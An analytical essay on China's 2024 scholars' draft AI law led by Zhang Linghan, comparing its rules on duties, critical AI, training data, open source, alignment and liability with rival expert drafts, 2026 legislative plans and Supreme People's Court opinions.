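Two years before her interview with The Paper, Zhang Linghan had led the drafting of the general AI law that she thinks China needs. The Artificial Intelligence Law (Scholar Proposed Draft) came out on 16 March 2024. It is laid out like a bill, with nine chapters and 96 articles, but seven experts wrote it and it has no legal force. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology released an English version in May, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024). AGORA's database entry, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)*, lists the text as proposed but not enacted, which could mislead because no state body had proposed it.

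### Who wrote it

Five of Zhang's six co-authors came from law universities in Xi'an, Shanghai, Chongqing and Wuhan, and from Beihang University in Beijing. The sixth, the engineer Cheng Ying, worked at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It is unknown who wrote which articles, so the rules in the draft cannot all be assumed to be Zhang's own ideas.

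The Institute of Data Law probably took part only through Zhang. The list of drafters gives her affiliation as China University of Political Science and Law, and nobody else on it comes from there. Her staff page at the university mentions her role in the draft but none for the institute. The Chinese text appeared on the WeChat account of a different body, the 数字法治研究院, whose name differs from the institute's (数据法治研究院) by one character. That body belongs to East China University of Political Science and Law in Shanghai, where another drafter worked.

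Zhang told Global Times that the draft could help prevent security risks and guide the industry's development and that it showed the world China's approach to governing AI.

### Who has which duties

The draft assigns duties to developers, providers and users. A company that trains a model to read medical scans is a developer, a second company that sells it as a service is a provider, and a hospital that runs it is a user. One company can have more than one role. The patient has none of these roles, but Article 35 protects anyone whose rights an AI system may significantly affect. Such a person could ask for an explanation, reject a decision made by AI alone, and have the provider redo it with human involvement.

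Developers and providers would have to assess a product's risks before offering it and keep the assessment for at least three years. "Critical AI" would carry extra duties. This covers AI used in critical information infrastructure, AI with a significant impact on a person's life, freedom or dignity, and foundation models (large models on which others build products) above certain levels of computing power, parameters and use. Other laws could add to the list.

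Companies behind critical AI would need a security department, a named person in charge, an emergency plan and an annual risk assessment. Providers would also have to register within seven working days of being notified that their system is critical.

The draft doesn't specify how large a foundation model must be for the law to cover it. This is sensible, because a threshold set in 2024 would already look dated, but companies couldn't tell from the law alone whether they were covered. Regulators would decide that, so much of the law's practical effect would depend on them.

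Article 37 relates closely to Zhang's work on delivery riders. It would bar employers from punishing or dismissing workers solely on the basis of an AI decision, and from using AI to extend working hours illegally. But the article is about employers and labour contracts, and many riders have no labour contract with the platform, so it might not protect the workers she has written about most.

### Training data and open source

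Under Article 24, a company could, for example, train a model on novels without asking or paying their authors, as long as the training served a different purpose from the novels' original one, did not affect their normal use, and did not unreasonably harm the authors' interests. The company would also have to mark its sources conspicuously.

This provision is generous to developers but less clear than it looks. If a model trained on novels then writes cheap ones that compete with the originals, a court would have to decide whether the harm is unreasonable, and the draft gives no further test. Developers could mark the sources in a known collection of books, but it is hard to see what a useful notice would look like for text gathered from millions of websites.

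The draft also allows copyright in content that people make with AI, depending on how much the user contributed. The copyright owner must be a person or an organisation. The user gets the rights unless the user and provider agree otherwise.

The draft gives open-source developers even more freedom. Article 95 puts "free and open-source AI" outside the law altogether. Article 90 exempts open-source foundation models from a rule that makes a provider jointly liable if it knows, or should know, that others are building illegal products on its model and does nothing. Free open-source models are already exempt under Article 95, so the Article 90 exemption presumably matters for open-source models that someone charges for.

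Read literally, Article 95 would exempt even a very powerful model from the duties on critical AI if its developer gave it away. This is a large gap because leading Chinese developers release models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi under open licences. The duties would probably still apply to a company selling a service built on a free model, because the service itself isn't free. The draft doesn't define "open source", so it is uncertain whether publishing a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) without its training data would qualify.

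### General-purpose AI and value alignment

Article 77 would require developers of general-purpose AI to make it safe and trustworthy "through value alignment and other technical means". Value alignment means getting a system to act on human values and intentions. Developers would also have to test the system's safety regularly, make it easier to explain, and report the results to the regulator.

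The Chinese term translated as "AGI" in this article, 通用人工智能, can mean either artificial general intelligence or general-purpose AI. The draft defines it as AI with broad cognitive capabilities that is usable in many fields, which arguably describes today's leading chatbots. Some English readers might instead take the article as a rule for a future machine that matches humans at everything.

A value alignment duty is unusual in a draft statute, but the article does not specify whose values count, how a developer would show that a model is aligned, or what the regulator should do after a bad result. The general penalties would apply, up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover in serious cases, but a regulator would find it hard to prove a breach without a standard for alignment.

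### Liability

A provider of ordinary AI would be liable for damage if it had failed in its duties under the law. A provider of critical AI would be liable unless it proved that it wasn't at fault. Users would be liable for their own fault. The draft also allows punitive damages when someone knows of a serious safety risk and fails to act, and public interest suits when a provider breaks the law and harms many people.

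Liang, who lost the Hangzhou chatbot case, would probably have lost under this draft too. Even if the chatbot had counted as critical AI, the company could have shown its precautions, and Liang had no proof of loss. The draft includes the public interest suits that Zhang wants for data information harm, but doesn't recognise that harm as a category or set standard sums for it.

### The rival drafts

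The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research academy, had published a model law seven months earlier, available in translation as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). The model law relies mainly on a "negative list" of AI activities that need a permit. It would also create a National AI Office to prevent overlapping regulation, according to the summary in Webster's forum of specialists, *Analyzing an expert proposal for China's artificial intelligence law* (2023). *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* keeps the negative list.

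Zhang's group chose a lighter system. Its draft requires licences only where other laws already do, and leaves supervision to existing departments under a coordinating mechanism. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) call the CASS model centralised and precautionary, and the scholars' draft flexible and tiered. That description is fair but incomplete. The open-source exemption is probably a bigger difference in practice than the tiers, because it removes some systems from the law entirely.

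In 2024 six of Zhang's seven drafters, including Zhang, contributed with Zhou Hui of CASS to a journal symposium, *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (Yang, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024). The journal's editors noted that scholars still disagreed about the aims, structure and specific rules of an AI law.

Zhejiang University released its expert draft, which has eight chapters and 99 articles, on 24 September 2026. The draft grades an AI system by what it can do, how reliable its judgement is, and how much harm the task could cause. The first two factors have four levels each and the third has three, making 48 combinations. Sun Xiaoxia, who heads the university's institute for digital law, told Red Star News that risk comes from a mismatch between these factors, however powerful the machine is. For example, an AI system might read ordinary medical scans well but be a poor choice for rare and difficult diseases.

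This is more precise than a single class of critical AI, because the same model can be safe for one job and dangerous for another, but it would be much harder to apply. Sun accepts that the team still has to work out how to test a system's "cognitive maturity" and how large a gap counts as a mismatch. Caixin reported that the Zhejiang draft is also meant to reduce duplicate compliance work for companies, but having 48 combinations might make that difficult.

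The scholars' draft has no specific rules for AI agents. Yang Feng (2026) reported in *浙大发布《人工智能法》建议稿2.0版* that Zhejiang University added detailed ones in a second version on 7 November 2026. An agent asked only to compare two restaurants' prices would not be allowed to place an order. Permission to carry out a task wouldn't automatically give the agent legal authority to make contracts for the user, and it wouldn't oblige other platforms to give the agent access. Companies would generally have 15 working days to answer a user's request for records of what the agent did. Access to these records would help with the problem of evidence, which Zhang's own proposals on agents leave unresolved.

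### Where official legislation stands

On 11 May 2026 China published two legislative plans. In one, the State Council, China's cabinet, promised to speed up "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI. The plan also covers separate laws or rules on data, computing power, algorithms, property rights, security and important uses of AI, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026).

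In the other, more cautious plan, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress asks the responsible bodies to research and draft AI legislation promptly, but promises a review only as circumstances allow, Legal Daily reported in July. China has therefore committed to working on a law but has set no firm date for passing one.

Meanwhile the courts have had to decide cases without one. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of opinions on AI disputes, noting that China still had no dedicated AI law. The opinions guide judges in applying existing statutes such as the Civil Code. Their main rules are:

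- a person or company is liable only if at fault, unless a statute provides otherwise
- a provider must act after a valid notice that its system is generating content that harms someone's reputation or privacy
- developers may generally train models on personal information that is already lawfully public, within reasonable limits and unless the person has refused
- courts may relieve free open-source developers of liability if they have publicly explained their code's functions and security risks.

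The court did not settle whether AI-generated content can have copyright or whether developers may train models on copyrighted works without permission. An Ranran (2026) describes the dispute over training in *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则*. Supporters of training without permission compare it to human learning and think it would cost too much to get permission from so many owners. Opponents reply that models sometimes reproduce the works or compete with them, and that existing copyright rules do not allow an exception for training.

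### Can one law be enough?

In her July 2026 interview with The Paper, Zhang said that AI legislation is a system and that one law can't realistically solve every problem. Her general law would settle the basic principles and main concerns and leave the rest to later, narrower laws.

This is mostly consistent with her having led a comprehensive draft, because her group clearly expected much of the regulation to come from other rules. The draft has only one short article on each of nine specific areas, from medical AI to self-driving cars, and it leaves many details to regulators, including the threshold for critical AI.

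But the draft also contains a copyright exception, a reversed burden of proof and large fines, which go well beyond basic principles. Zhang may now want a less detailed law than the one her group wrote in 2024. Or she may be adapting to official policy, since she cites the State Council's plan in the interview and her two layers closely match it. She doesn't discuss the 2024 draft there, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

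Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at CASS, makes a stronger version of her point, which would mean delaying the general law. He told Legal Daily that China's path is to make rules for separate fields first and a unified law when conditions are ripe. He thinks this produces more precise rules and gives lawmakers experience to draw on. In the same interview, Dai Xin of Peking University said legislation should concentrate on the framework, such as which bodies decide which questions and by what procedures.

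Courts have shown that existing law can resolve some AI disputes. *Surge in AI-related court cases* (Phoebe Zhang, 2026) reports that judges in Hangzhou relied on existing labour law to rule against a company that fired a worker after telling him AI could replace him. Yet experts in the article warn that the lack of a unified framework is making the surge of cases harder to handle. Zhang's order seems better for questions that judges can't settle by interpretation, such as who supervises large models. For labour disputes and ordinary negligence, Zhi's patience does little harm.

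### Has the draft influenced official rules?

Several of the draft's proposals resemble parts of the court's opinions, but most of the matches have a simpler explanation.

| Proposal in the scholars' draft | Official position by autumn 2026 | Other likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Providers must act after a valid notice | In the court's opinions, for harm to personal rights such as reputation | Article 1195 of the Civil Code |
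| Fault-based liability for ordinary AI | In the court's opinions, as the default rule | Article 1165 of the Civil Code |
| Presumed fault for critical AI | Absent from the court's opinions | None needed |
| Exemption for free open-source AI | In the court's opinions, in a narrower form | The court's own reasoning about profit and control |
| Training on copyrighted works without permission | Left open by the court | None needed |

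The rule on notices is the closest match. Both texts require the victim to supply initial evidence and proof of identity, and both mention blocking the prompts that produce the harmful content. But the notice requirements come from the Civil Code, and Jiang Peishan explains in *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026) that the court's drafters reasoned by analogy with the code's rules for internet platforms. Blocking prompts is an obvious way to adapt those rules to chatbots, so two groups could easily have thought of it separately.

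The court's rule on open source is a better candidate for the draft's influence, because the Civil Code has no special rule for open source. Zhao Jingwu, one of the seven drafters, welcomed the court's rule in an interview with Guangming Online and said it gives innovators room to make mistakes. That shows he agrees with the rule, but not that he inspired it. The court justified the rule with the old and widely shared argument that developers who offer their code for free earn nothing from licensing it and have little control over how others use it.

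The court's exemption is also much narrower. It covers "some of the code modules" needed to develop AI software, and the developer must disclose the risks. You Yunting, a lawyer, checked the licences of several leading Chinese models and doubts in *最高院出台新规* (2026) that they meet this condition. The licences of DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 have only a general disclaimer. The scholars' draft would not have required the makers of free models to disclose the risks.

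Huang Jiahuan (2026) reports in *首次将“开源开放”设为独立章节* that a draft regulation in Hangzhou would moderately widen the fair use of training data and has a chapter on open source. Both ideas resemble those in the scholars' draft, but they have closer possible sources than a group led from Beijing. Zhejiang University's team worked on its own draft alongside research for Hangzhou's AI regulation, and several large AI companies based in the city have an interest in both changes.

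The official effort to make a comprehensive law began before the scholars' draft. In 2023, before Zhang's group had published anything, Webster's forum was already discussing the AI law that the State Council had announced.

Some influence is still plausible. Zhang advises several official bodies, Cheng Ying worked at a ministry's research institute, and the court consulted scholars while preparing its opinions, though their names aren't in Jiang's account. Even similar wording would be weak evidence of influence, because Chinese AI lawyers share so much vocabulary. For example, Zhejiang University's November draft divides liability for agents by fault, control and contribution to the damage, much as Zhang had proposed in July, but both may have drawn on the same ideas in tort law.

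The planned national law will be a better test of the draft's influence. If it lets companies train on copyrighted works without payment but requires them to mark their sources, the evidence will be much stronger, because that combination is unusual and doesn't come from the Civil Code.
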